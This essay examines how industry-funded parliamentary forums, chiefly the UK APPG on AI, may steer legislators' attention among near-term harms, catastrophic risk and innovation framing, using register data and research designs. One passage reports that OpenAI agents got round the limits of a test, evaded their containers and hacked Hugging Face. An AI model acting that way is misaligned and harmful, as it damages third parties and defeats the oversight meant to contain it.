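# How industry-funded policy forums shape which AI risks legislators take seriously

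## Policy forums, their funders and three ways of describing AI risk

Companies that build, sell or advise on artificial intelligence (AI) help pay for many of the meetings, briefings, fellowships and study trips where legislators learn about the technology. The subjects and speakers chosen may affect which risks legislators take seriously, and so which laws they think are worth writing.

The All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) is a British example. Founded in January 2017, it brings together MPs and peers from several parties, who chair at least six evidence sessions a year in Parliament. A think tank called Big Innovation Centre acts as its secretariat, running the programme, producing the reports and looking after partners, according to the group's programme for 2026 and 2027 (APPG AI, 2026). The companies that paid for this work in 2024 included Deloitte,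 EY, PwC and two law firms, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence APPG*, an unofficial copy of the group's register entries.

On 26 January 2026 the group met in a House of Lords committee room to hear about the next wave of AI. Five people gave evidence: Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta and now chairman of a start-up; a quantum physicist; a Cambridge professor who works on AI in medicine; the chief AI officer of the software company IFS; and a partner at Osborne Clarke, one of the law firms that had paid for the secretariat. Birgitte Andersen, the chief executive of Big Innovation Centre, acted as rapporteur. APPG AI's *AI Horizon Scanning* (2026), the published record, shows most of the speakers treating artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do most of what a human mind can) as a longer-term concern. Its summary warns against letting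 "speculative future risks" distract from present needs. That may be sound advice, and the speakers might have given it to any audience, but none of them specialises in catastrophic risk. Including such a specialist would probably have changed the record.

### Why legislators use outside forums, and why companies pay

A policy forum is a standing group, panel, event series, fellowship or study trip through which outsiders brief legislators or their staff on a subject. All-party parliamentary groups (APPGs) are the best-known British kind. There were 543 of them when Parliament dissolved in May 2024, according to *All Party Parliamentary Groups (APPGs) and researchers*, a King's College London guide for academics. They have no formal status and, unlike select committees, cannot summon witnesses or require the government to answer their reports. The APPG on AI nonetheless describes itself as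 the "only permanent, authoritative voice within the UK Parliament" on AI, which a newcomer could easily take for an official role.

Legislators go to these groups because they lack the time and capacity to gather evidence themselves. The House of Commons Library gives MPs impartial briefings, but its researchers have to cover every subject that comes before the House. The US Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. An outside secretariat fills part of the gap by finding experts, booking rooms and writing up what people said. Charities do this as readily as companies. The homelessness charity Crisis, for instance, runs the secretariat of the APPG for Ending Homelessness. King's College London warned researchers that when an outside organisation guides a group's work, the organisation's priorities may influence the group's policy aims and how its meetings are structured.

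Companies have ordinary reasons to pay. Big Innovation Centre's *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) Secretariat*, a page that invites industry partners to join, offers them early news of public consultations, the chance to question policymakers, and receptions for around 200 senior guests, often on the terrace of Parliament. Associates receive invitations before the public does, and advisory board members help the parliamentary officers shape the group's strategy. Companies can also use the events for publicity. The law firm CMS, another registered payer, published its own article on the January session, *Yan LeCun in conversation with the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), four days after the event. None of this is improper, and the secretariat states that it follows anti-lobbying and transparency guidelines. But on the same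 page it also promises partners an opportunity to affect the "social, political, and regulatory landscape for years to come", and companies that pay presumably hope to do so.

Industry funding means money, staff, venues or travel from companies or trade associations with a commercial stake in AI rules. It includes Deloitte's payments towards the AI group's secretariat, because Deloitte sells advice about AI, though it is not known for building it. Philanthropic funding comes from foundations or individual donors with no related product to sell. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, has paid for the Horizon fellowships, which place technology specialists in US congressional offices. However, its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, also invested in the AI developer Anthropic, and donors with such holdings are best treated as borderline. Some forums have a mix of funders.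 The secretariat of a second British group takes money from the accountancy body ACCA, the insurer Zurich and the non-profit Open Data Institute, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data and Emerging Technologies APPG*.

Companies also reach legislators outside forums, by lobbying them directly and by hiring people who hold public posts. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, objected that the chair of the government research agency ARIA would keep that post while taking a lobbying job at Anthropic.

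### Three themes

Most of what legislators hear about the dangers of AI falls under one of three themes.

Near-term harms are those that AI already causes or is about to cause, such as discrimination, fraud, deepfakes, job loss and the copying of creative work. In September 2026 Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, published a report on AI in public services. In *ORG and MPs call for public sector use of AI to be regulated*, it complained of opaque systems that escape scrutiny when departments buy them. Allison Gardner, the Labour MP who co-chairs the AI group, wrote one of the report's forewords.

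Catastrophic risks are possible mass-scale harms from advanced AI, such as those from weapons misuse or loss of human control. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers had written to Prime Minister Andy Burnham, asking him to back a bill against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. Fifteen former ministers signed the letter, which the campaign group ControlAI published. The government declined to support the bill.

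The innovation framing presents AI mainly as a source of growth and competitiveness that regulation may endanger. In this framing, the danger is falling behind. The AI group's March 2026 programme on "AI Growth Zones" covered which regulatory flexibilities the zones should have and how to secure good governance "without slowing innovation".

The themes overlap heavily, as cyberattacks show. In July 2026 several OpenAI agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) got round the limits on a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In a letter to the minister for AI, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), Onwurah raised the incident and asked whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still enough. The incident is a near-term harm because a company was actually hacked. It is also an example of what writers on catastrophic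 risk call loss of control, because the agents evaded the people who were supposed to contain them. The AI group's programme puts cyber security under global leadership, where the concern is Britain's standing.

### A rule for coding agendas

Attention share is the proportion of sessions, speakers, questions or documents given to each theme. Computing it requires a classification rule that two people could apply separately with mostly the same results.

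One possible method is to count keywords. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the technical documents that seven AI developers published between 2022 and 2025, along with papers from leading AI conferences, for terms tied to particular risks. Of about 18,000 conference papers in 2025, ten dealt with harm to users' thinking or mental health. Keyword counts suit a corpus of that size but work badly on a single agenda, because organisers tend to mention many topics. The Growth Zones agenda includes the words "safety", "privacy", "security" and "AGI", yet the session was about attracting investment.

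A simpler rule goes by purpose:

1. Give each item one point. An item is one session, one talk, one parliamentary question or one document.
2. Read the title and ask what loss the item invites legislators to prevent. Harm to people now or soon counts as near-term harms, mass-scale harm or loss of control as catastrophic risks, and lost growth or competitiveness as the innovation framing.
3. If the title points to two themes, give each half a point.
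4. If the title settles nothing, read the published agenda and divide the point equally among the themes that have a heading of their own.
5. If no theme fits, code the item as "other" and keep it in the total. The AI group's planned session on computer hardware, in March 2027, belongs there.

A theme's attention share is its points divided by the number of items. Four of the AI group's sessions are examples of this calculation.

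| Session | Near-term harms | Catastrophic risks | Innovation framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Growth Zones (March 2026) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AI in welfare: fairness, accountability and the protection of citizens (November 2026) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| How can privacy power the AI revolution? (June 2025) | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| Horizon scanning (January 2026) | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ |
| Attention share of the four | 46% | 8% | 46% |

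The titles are enough to classify the sessions on Growth Zones and on welfare. APPG AI's *How can Privacy Power the AI Revolution?* (2025) combines protection for individuals with a hope of growth, so its point is split between the two. The title of the horizon-scanning session doesn't indicate a category, but the agenda had separate headings on AGI and how to align it with human aims, on the privacy and authenticity problems of AI-made content, and on making Britain a leader in quantum-enabled AI. The percentages only illustrate the arithmetic, since four hand-picked sessions cannot represent a whole programme.

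The rule has two weaknesses. It requires judgement, so when a few doubtful items could change a result, reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single figure. It also measures the time spent on a risk, not opinions about it. The January session scores a third of a point for catastrophic risk, although the published findings advised legislators to postpone the subject. Where a record of the discussion exists, a coder should note dismissals separately.

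The evidence on funding comes from three disclosure systems. In the UK, all-party parliamentary groups must register outside support worth more than £1,500 a year from a single source. Organisations that lobby EU institutions declare their budgets and interests in the public EU Transparency Register. In the United States, the Lobbying Disclosure Act requires quarterly reports on spending, issues and the bodies contacted. None of these systems requires anyone to disclose how a briefing divided its time between themes, so that information has to come from agendas, transcripts and reports.

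### The question, and the events that moved everyone

The testable question is then whether legislators' attention would have differed without the sponsors' money. Nobody can observe the same legislators over the same years without that money, so researchers have to estimate the difference using comparisons. The main obstacle is that some events changed what every legislator was thinking about, regardless of who funded the forums.

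OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and AI went from a specialist subject to something constituents used at home and at work. On 1 and 2 November 2023 the British government held the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the EU signed a declaration that accepted the possibility of catastrophic harm from the most capable models. The mood among governments had changed by the Paris summit of February 2025, where the US Vice-President, JD Vance, argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 shifted attention back towards the risks. By early December, PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026) reported that Burnham, whose government had turned down the superintelligence bill in September, had warned that AI could develop faster than humans can control it.

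A simple before-and-after count will therefore mislead. Suppose that the innovation framing rose from 30 to 50 per cent of the AI questions asked by MPs who attended a sponsored forum, and from 30 to 45 per cent among MPs who did not. Shared events would account for most of the rise, and the forum for at most five points. Even that gap might have another source, because MPs who choose to attend may already have been leaning towards the innovation framing, and a sponsor may prefer a forum whose members share its outlook. The gap also would not show the effect of the sponsor's money, because an unsponsored forum might have held the same sessions with the same speakers. A proper test therefore also needs forums with different funders, or a forum whose funders changed. The comparison could also understate the forum's effect if attenders pass on what they heard to colleagues who did not attend.

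Views within industry also differ. LeCun told the January session that people could not let a handful of companies on the US west coast, or in China, control the AI systems through which they get their information. He asked governments to support open models, which anyone can adapt, and argued that heavy regulation favours large firms because they can more easily afford to comply. At the same session, Bob De Caux of IFS wanted more obligations for high-impact agents: a named operator for each one, records of its actions that an auditor can check, and incident reports. Mark Taylor of Osborne Clarke was chiefly concerned that data protection and copyright law might hold back synthetic data, which is artificial data made to resemble real records. Law firms and consultancies stand to earn fees from new AI rules as well as from the spread of AI, so their interests may differ from those of developers.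 A forum with many corporate sponsors may show legislators real disagreements between companies while leaving out subjects that none of the companies has a reason to raise.

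## How funding could change attention without buying votes

Funding can influence which issues legislators notice without any bargain over votes. Sponsors can help choose a forum's topics and speakers, pay for research and staff time that legislators would otherwise go without, and fund the experts whom legislators later consult. Their executives can also become familiar to legislators by seeing them every few weeks. Sponsors may have good intentions, and some of this may leave legislators better informed.

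### Choosing topics and speakers

The idea that people can shape politics by keeping a subject off the agenda owes much to Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz. *Two Faces of Power* (1962) began with a disagreement between sociologists, who kept finding that a few people held power in American towns, and political scientists, who kept finding that many people shared it. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), Bachrach and Baratz argued that researchers had wrongly looked for power only where people were making decisions. They coined the term "nondecision-making" for what happens when people use a community's values, myths and procedures to keep all but "safe" questions from coming up for decision. Researchers who study only votes will miss it, because no vote takes place.

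Bachrach and Baratz held that A has power over B only if the two want different things and B gives way for fear of a sanction. Without the threat, A has at most influence. A forum's sponsors do not normally threaten MPs, but they can stop paying the secretariat, so the people who draft the programme may face a sanction that the MPs in the audience never notice.

Such pressure may leave no trace. Bachrach and Baratz discuss a president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass. All his proposals become law, but this does not show he has power over Congress. A secretariat that suggests only the sessions its sponsors will welcome is in a similar position. It appears to run its own programme, and there will be no letter in which a sponsor refused a topic.

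The choice of speakers matters even when the topic is fixed. A session on AI in recruitment could be about applicants whom the software wrongly rejects or about the money employers save, depending on who gives evidence. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed a policy expert at a British think tank who described companies hosting workshops for policymakers to influence which AI harms are seen as important. A former congressional staffer told them that companies like to argue in the "technical weeds", where they have more data than anyone else. Technical discussions also tend to exclude civil society groups, which may have a stake in the policy but no engineers.

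### Free research and staff time

American evidence fits poorly with the common idea that donors buy legislators' votes, as Hall and Deardorff (2006) pointed out in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*. One careful study of farm groups implied that they had bought votes by raising their contributions by only $180 during the debate on the 1985 farm bill and $130 during the 1990 one, which is implausibly little. Lobbyists also spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which is odd if they want to change minds. And think tanks get plenty of access without giving campaign money.

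Hall and Deardorff argue instead that lobbying is mainly a subsidy, "a matching grant of policy information, political intelligence, and legislative labor". In their account, a legislator who wants to affect a policy has to draft amendments, build coalitions and negotiate. Time and staff are limited, and every legislator cares about several issues, some more than others. When lobbyists do part of the work on one issue, the legislator can get more done on it in the same hours, even though the legislator's preferences stay the same.

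Suppose an MP's office has 20 hours a month for AI and splits them equally between economic growth and errors in the benefits system. It produces one piece of work an hour, such as a parliamentary question or a page of a speech. A company then supplies research that halves the time needed for each piece on growth. If the office keeps to the same hours, it produces 20 pieces on growth and 10 on benefits. Growth's share of its output rises from 50 to 67 per cent, although the MP has not changed any opinions or spent less time on benefits.

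Hall and Deardorff wrote about direct lobbying of the US Congress, but extending their model to a British parliamentary group seems reasonable, since a secretariat gives labour to legislators who have already chosen the subject. Hall and Deardorff also accept that lobbyists sometimes try to change legislators' preferences, but they consider the conditions for this fairly uncommon.

Subsidised staff may affect which policies an office pursues as well as how much work it does. Companies have helped to pay for technically trained staffers in Congress, and the former staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that extra technical expertise sometimes made offices less likely to pursue the most extreme forms of regulation. The staffers may have brought an industry outlook with them, or they may equally have spotted bad drafting.

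### Experts, familiarity and status

Legislators who know they lack expertise go to people who have it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that in AI this expertise often comes from the dominant technology companies, which have their own interests. Many academics, the obvious alternative, have ties to the same firms. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, who compared technology companies' funding of research with the tobacco industry's, found that a large majority of the computer science academics they studied had at some point worked for or taken money from a big technology company.

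Funding can change which views get attention without changing what any academic thinks. Companies can look for academics who already hold convenient views and give them professorships, teaching relief or seats on advisory boards. Those academics then have more time to write and more invitations to speak, while academics with other views carry on as before.

Legislators may also not know that an argument comes from people with industry ties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) examines a widely noticed article that urged governments to hold AI policy to a high standard of evidence. Five of the article's 17 authors had for-profit affiliations that it did not disclose. One was Meta's vice-president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies. The article later gained a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but the note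 did not name them. The argument may still be right, but a legislator who thought it came only from university researchers would have weighed it differently.

Familiarity is the hardest of these routes to document. Legislators tend to return the calls of people they have met at salon dinners and receptions. Status works similarly. One employee of an EU think tank told Wei and colleagues that politicians like being close to "the cool tech CEO". Another interviewee said companies promote "the builders" as the only people who really understand AI, and so as the people to believe when they say they aren't worried about its risks. An event's agenda would show that a chief executive spoke, but not how much more seriously the audience took that person than the academic who followed.

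### A forum with six sessions

A hypothetical example illustrates how much partial control could matter. A forum holds six sessions a year with four speakers each, for a total of 24 talks. Without sponsor influence, it would give two sessions each to near-term harms, catastrophic risks and the innovation framing. Sponsors then gain a say over two topics, and replace one session on near-term harms and one on catastrophic risks with sessions on growth. They also nominate half the speakers at every session, and their nominees talk about how regulation affects growth, whatever the session's title.

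| What sponsors influence | Talks on near-term harms | Talks on catastrophic risks | Talks on innovation | Innovation share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 8 | 8 | 33% |
| Two topics | 4 | 4 | 16 | 67% |
| Half the speakers | 4 | 4 | 16 | 67% |
| Two topics and half the speakers | 2 | 2 | 20 | 83% |

Sponsors have the same effect here whether they choose two of the six topics or half the speakers, but only their choice of topics would show up in a list of session titles. If they chose only speakers, the titles would still divide evenly among the three themes. Researchers who code titles should therefore also code talks wherever transcripts exist.

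The assumption about nominees is deliberately strong. If only one of the two nominees at each session turned to growth, the combined effect would be 75 per cent instead of 83. If sponsors picked the same topics and speakers as the secretariat would have, nothing would change. Sponsors who wanted to emphasise catastrophe could produce an equally large shift in that direction.

Legislators also hear about AI from constituents, debates and newspapers. Suppose an MP attends all six sessions and meets the subject 72 more times in a year through these other sources, with the three themes evenly balanced. The innovation share of everything the MP hears then rises from 33 to 46 per cent, rather than to 83. An MP who attends three sessions would reach about 40 per cent. Large changes in a forum's agenda may therefore produce fairly small changes in what its members say in the chamber.

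### What the interviews found

Wei and colleagues tried to find out which of these routes AI companies use in the United States. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes, one of them with a group. Two interviewees had worked in Congress, five were academics or researchers, six came from American civil society (including think tanks and a foundation) and four came from European or British think tanks. None was then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI models. The interviewer showed each person a table of possible mechanisms and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

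Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Thirteen interviewees named advocacy, which covers private meetings, dinners and informational panels. Ten named academic capture, meaning influence over universities and researchers, and nine named information management, meaning companies withholding information or releasing it selectively. Media influence and status each came up in seven interviews. Only four interviewees thought donations and gifts were an important channel at the time, which fits Hall and Deardorff's doubts about vote buying.

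These numbers do not measure influence. Agenda-setting is not nearly four times as effective as donations just because 15 people named it. Interviewees may have named the methods they could see, and the table they had just read may have prompted some answers. Wei and colleagues chose people for their expertise and availability, not at random. Nobody inside the companies described what the money was for, and no interview can show what legislators would have discussed without it. The study does offer descriptions of how influence might work from people who had watched it closely.

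Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that results from industry influence on policymakers and goes against the public interest, so a good law that companies lobbied for is not capture. By this definition, funding could change what legislators pay attention to without causing capture, if the new subjects deserved the time or if no law followed. Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, although many disliked how much influence companies had.

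The economist George Stigler, who set out the classic version of the theory in 1971, was concerned that established firms would welcome regulation because it kept competitors out. Later writers added the opposite case, in which firms secure rules that are too weak, or none. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees feared weak regulation or none, and only three talked about firms using AI policy against competitors.

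### Four rival hypotheses

People who agree that companies influence legislators still disagree about the direction of that influence. Four hypotheses cover most of the debate, and each makes a different prediction about a forum's records.

| Hypothesis | What sponsors want | What the records should show once sponsorship begins |
|---|---|---|
| Distraction | Talk of catastrophe, to draw attention from present harms or to justify rules that rivals cannot afford | Catastrophic risks gain share and near-term harms lose it |
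| Dismissal | Doubt about catastrophe, which speakers call speculative | Catastrophic risks lose share, or keep it while speakers tell legislators to wait |
| Innovation | Talk of growth and competitiveness | The innovation framing gains share from both kinds of risk |
| Selection | Forums that already share their outlook | The tilt was there before the money, and shares do not move |

The distraction hypothesis has been around since the release of ChatGPT. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, quotes the journalist Kevin Roose on sceptics who thought that AI labs were "stoking fear out of self-interest". In *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work*, Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025) make the related complaint that AI safety research concentrates on misuse and existential risk and gives less attention to jobs. They may be right about the imbalance, but they offer no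 evidence that company money caused it or that legislators adopted the same priorities.

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, examine the safety frameworks in which several AI developers promise extra safeguards if tests show that a model has reached a dangerous level of capability. They argue that companies present the tests as rigorous, which suggests that voluntary frameworks are enough, but also present the science of testing as "nascent", which suggests that it is too soon for binding law. Anthropic made the second point about SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, calling nascency "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge do not claim that the safety techniques fail, and a sincere researcher might also call the science immature. But their account suggests that a sponsored forum could discuss catastrophic risks at length and still steer legislators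 away from regulating them. Coders who want to detect this need to record each speaker's recommended remedy as well as the theme.

The version of the hypothesis about rivals' costs looks weaker. SB 1047 would have placed documentation and review duties on the largest developers, for a narrow class of advanced models. Big firms that wanted catastrophe rules to keep others out would have had reason to support it, but large parts of the industry fought it, according to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*. An economist told Wei and colleagues that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. Another interviewee thought companies had no reason to seek protection yet because they had not commercialised their products. That was a fair point in early 2024 but is out of date now.

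The distraction hypothesis also depends on legislators having a fixed amount of concern, so that worrying more about one danger means worrying less about another. That isn't obviously true, but experiments can test it. The agents that hacked Hugging Face gave legislators a reason to worry about both.

Casper and colleagues provide the best support for the dismissal hypothesis. They collected recent calls to wait for more evidence before regulating AI. In one, Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote that discussion of AI's marginal risks (the dangers it adds to those of existing computer systems) still rested on "research questions and hypotheticals". They set these calls beside a doctor's testimony to Congress on tobacco in 1965 and a paper against climate action from 1990, and invited readers to guess which was which. The resemblance is real, but it proves less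 than it seems to because honest scientists have also asked for more evidence, sometimes correctly. Casper and colleagues also warn against treating everyone who makes the argument as one camp. Those who make it include two Princeton researchers who are well-known critics of exaggerated claims about AI.

The distinction between substantive and process regulation could help separate caution from delay. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, while process regulation concerns how they work, for example by requiring them to register models, report incidents or document risks. Doubt about the evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive regulation, but it is a poor reason to postpone process regulation, which would produce the missing evidence. If sponsors' speakers call catastrophe unproven but support incident reporting, they probably do want to know more.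 If they oppose both kinds of regulation, delay becomes a more plausible motive, although some firms may simply object to the paperwork.

The call for evidence extends beyond catastrophic risks. Casper and colleagues quote an adviser who said much the same about discrimination by AI. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has described both "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" as the enemy, according to Transformer's *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*. Sponsors who share his view would want legislators to hear less about both kinds of risk, as the innovation hypothesis predicts.

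That hypothesis has the most systematic evidence. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) coded 100 news articles on AI regulation, 25 from a set collected by experts and 75 from Reuters coverage around three AI summits. They found arguments that served to justify industry influence in 49 of the articles. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16 per cent of all articles, followed by complaints about red tape (15 per cent), appeals to the national interest, and competitiveness (12 per cent). None of the 11 recurring arguments they identified relied on the danger of catastrophe.

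There are reasons for caution about these figures. The first 25 articles came from a set that researchers had compiled on capture, and the innovation argument appeared in only 13 per cent of the Reuters sample. Two people coded each article, and before discussing their differences they had chosen exactly the same mechanisms of influence for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They were also looking for arguments against rules, so they would probably have missed a company that talked up catastrophe to get rules. Birhane and colleagues make no causal claim, and they studied newspaper coverage rather than briefings.

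Politicians have their own reasons to talk about growth, since they want jobs in their constituencies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes a belief among policymakers worldwide that removing safety oversight will bring security through dominance in AI. Companies encourage this belief, and one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described them invoking a race with China. But governments can fear losing such a race without a sponsor's encouragement. If an MP's speeches mention competitiveness more often after a year of sponsored sessions, ministers may have influenced the change more than the forum did.

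Every study of forum funding has to rule out selection, in which sponsors fund forums that already share their priorities. Hall and Deardorff's theory predicts selection, because lobbyists give subsidies to allies. Funding can still have an effect when sponsors choose allies. Suppose two forums each hold six sessions a year, one on growth and the other on present harms, and a sponsor pays for the first to hold nine. Each forum's mix of topics stays the same and no speaker says anything different, but growth's share of all sessions rises from 50 to 60 per cent. Under selection alone, neither the mix within each forum nor the number of sessions should change. Under selection combined with a subsidy, the mix should stay the same but the number of sessions should rise, so researchers should count total sessions as well as topic shares.

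### What a convincing test needs

A convincing test would follow several funded and unfunded forums before and after a change in funding. The estimated effect of the money is the change in the funded forums minus the change in the others, so the two groups need not start at the same level. If the innovation share rises from 35 to 55 per cent in forums that gain a sponsor and from 30 to 42 per cent in forums that do not, the estimate is 20 minus 12, or 8 percentage points.

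Comparing funded forums with the unfunded ones controls for events that affect everyone, such as the release of ChatGPT. In 2026 the Trump administration began discussing government review of powerful models before release, a Biden-era idea that its own officials had mocked, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. A reversal of that size would affect the agenda of any forum in Washington, whoever paid for it.

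The comparison works only if the two groups' agendas would have changed in the same way had funding stayed the same. Researchers can check this by comparing the groups over several years before the funding changed. They also need to know why it changed. If a company starts paying because a forum has just elected a chair who shares its views, the chair, rather than the money, may explain the new agenda. Funding changes with unrelated causes, such as a merger, a cut in the sponsor's budget or a new rule on gifts, provide better evidence. Losing a sponsor is as informative as gaining one. If a foundation with no product to sell replaces a company as the funder, researchers can separate the effect of company money from the effect of having any money at all. The people who code the agendas should not know which forums had sponsors.

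The practical difficulty is that a forum with six sessions a year has few to compare. Each session accounts for 17 percentage points, so one forum's share will vary widely by chance. If each session has roughly one chance in three of being about innovation, researchers would need about 32 sessions in each group, before and after the change, to distinguish the 33-point effect of choosing two topics from chance. Six forums could hold that many in a year. To detect a 10-point effect, researchers would need about 360 sessions in each group, or 60 years of one forum's meetings. A study of a few AI forums could therefore detect sponsors who had largely taken over a programme, but it could easily miss a modest influence, so finding no effect would not rule one out.

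## What UK registers show about sponsors and agendas

To test whether sponsors change a forum's agenda, researchers need to know who paid, how much and from what date. Some of this information is public for British all-party parliamentary groups (APPGs). The House of Commons first made rules on registering these groups in December 1985, according to its Committee on Standards, and Parliament publishes a new edition of the register about every six weeks. The APPG on AI also publishes its programmes and the names of its advisory board, so anyone can compare its funding with its agenda over several years.

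### How to read an entry

When support from one source exceeds £1,500 in a calendar year, the register gives the exact sum of any money. For benefits in kind, such as secretariat work or a reception, it gives a value band £1,500 wide, starting at £1,501 to £3,000. Sometimes a donor pays another organisation to act as secretariat, and the Parliamentary Commissioner for Standards' *Guide to the Rules on All-Party Parliamentary Groups* (2015), an earlier edition of the rules, required groups to explain this in their entries. The House approved stricter rules in July 2023, as Hansard's *All-party Parliamentary Groups* (2023) records. Each group must now have exactly four officers and at least 20 members, according to PoliticsHome's *Charities Suffer From APPG Rule Changes*.

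The chair is automatically the group's main contact. The official form also lets a group name a contact for enquiries outside Parliament, as shown in a copy that Policy Connect (2024) filled in for one of the groups it runs. The AI group named Birgitte Andersen of Big Innovation Centre.

The AI group's fullest entry dates from October 2024 and appears in *APPG Register Changes* (2026), where the civic technology charity mySociety compares successive editions of the official register.

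| Line | Content | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit type | Benefits in kind | The group received a service instead of cash |
| Source | Big Innovation Centre | The body that supplied the service, whoever bore the cost |
| Description | Big Innovation Centre acts as secretariat, and 19 organisations pay it to do so | The sponsors |
| Value | £90,001–91,500 | The estimated worth of the service |
| Period | 21 October 2024 to 20 October 2025 | The year the service covers |
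| Registered | 6 November 2024 | 16 days after the service began |

The AI group's figure was probably a forecast of the value of Big Innovation Centre's work, because a form that Policy Connect (2026) completed for another of its groups asks for an estimate of what the donated staff time is worth and for the band the group expects in the coming year. The sponsors may have paid more or less than this in total.

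### Why nobody can see each sponsor's share

The entry lists the sponsors' names and gives one cost band for the whole service, but it doesn't show how much each sponsor paid. If the 19 sponsors had split the cost equally, each would have paid between £4,700 and £4,800. The entry would be the same if one firm had paid £60,000 and the other 18 about £1,700 each.

The gap exists because the register records secretariat work as a gift from the secretariat, even when companies pay for it. When companies give money directly to a group, the register shows how much each one gave, such as Heineken's £4,950 to the All-Party Parliamentary Beer Group and the defence company Babcock's £25,000 to the group on the AUKUS security pact. If those companies had paid a consultancy to run the same groups, the register would have shown only a value band, not each company's payment.

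The 2015 guide partly addressed this. A consultancy that ran a group had to disclose its commercial clients, and a charity or other non-profit that ran one had to disclose any company that had given it more than £5,000 over the previous 12 months. If the AI group's funders had contributed equally to its 2024 total, each would have given just under that limit. These lists also cover all of an organisation's work, so they don't show whose money went to which group.

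### Nine years of sponsors

Parallel Parliament's copy of the AI group's entries stops in May 2024. mySociety's comparisons fill in the later ones.

| Entry begins | Sponsors named |
|---|---|
| January 2017 | Barclays, BP, Deloitte, KPMG, Olswang, Oxford University, PwC |
| July 2017, 2018 and 2019 | None |
| January 2020 | Blue Prism, British Standards Institution, CMS, Creative England, Deloitte, Dufrain, Megger, Microsoft, Omni Telemetry, Oracle, Osborne Clarke, PwC, Rialto |
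| January 2021 and 2022 | British Standards Institution, Capita, CMS, Deloitte, Dufrain, Osborne Clarke, PwC |
| January 2023 and 2024 | British Standards Institution, Brunel University, CMS, Deloitte, EY, Osborne Clarke, PwC |
| October 2024 | Capgemini, CMS, Cognizant, Deloitte, EY, Osborne Clarke; British Standards Institution, Brunel University, Centre for the Governance of AI, Innovate UK, Queen Mary University of London; BT, Duolingo, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Santander; AMI Limited, Favom, Uptitude, WindWorkX |
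| January 2026 | None |

Few of these organisations build AI, and hardly any build the most capable models. Microsoft is the obvious exception, and it appears only in the 2020 entry. The regular payers sell advice. Deloitte is in every entry that names anyone, and so is CMS, if one counts Olswang, the law firm that became part of it. Accountancy, consulting and law firms were four of the seven sponsors at the start and five of the seven in January 2024. In the longer list of October 2024 they were six of 19, still the largest block, alongside five public, academic or non-profit bodies, four large companies that mostly use AI or sell equipment and services around it, and four smaller firms. (AMI Limited was a supporter well before LeCun set up his similarly named start-up, AMI Labs.)

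Most of the regular sponsors therefore gain from both the spread of AI and rules about it, so they have little reason to want legislators to ignore, ban or pause AI.

The group's current funding is harder to make out. In February 2026 the 19 names disappeared from the register because the year they covered had ended, and for some weeks the group had no registered benefits. Parallel Parliament's *All Party Parliamentary Groups*, a list from March 2026, records none. On 30 March the group registered a new entry covering 26 January to 20 October 2026. According to mySociety, the entry gives Big Innovation Centre as the source, "Secretariat" as the description and £49,501 to £51,000 as the value, and it lists no sponsors. It was unchanged in the 29 June edition. The value is equivalent to about £68,000 over a full year, roughly a quarter less than in 2024–25.

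Big Innovation Centre may have covered the cost from its general income, as it may have done between 2017 and 2019, when the entries also named no sponsors. Or sponsors may have paid without being named. Something similar happened with a newer group on data centres, whose entry at first gave only the word "Secretariat" and a value of £24,001 to £25,500. According to mySociety, an update on 29 May 2026 added that Google and ARK Data Centres were paying the consultancy iNHouse Communications to run the group, and raised the value to £39,001 to £40,500.

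Even register entries that name funders may be incomplete. The AI group's programme for 2023 and 2024 thanks 13 supporters, but only six of them are in the register entries that began in January 2023 and January 2024. The other seven, including BT, Cognizant and Hewlett Packard Enterprise, are missing, while PwC is in the register but not among the supporters thanked. Some supporters may have joined after the group filed its entry or paid too little to be registered, and Parallel Parliament's copy of the register is unofficial. Still, comparisons of the group's funders over time are likely to contain errors of this size.

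### Seats on the board

According to APPG AI's 2023–24 programme, representatives of its partner organisations sat on a permanent advisory board, which met quarterly to "co-set strategy on topics" and comment on the group's output. All 13 sponsors had a seat. On some dates, the board met for an hour immediately before the evidence session.

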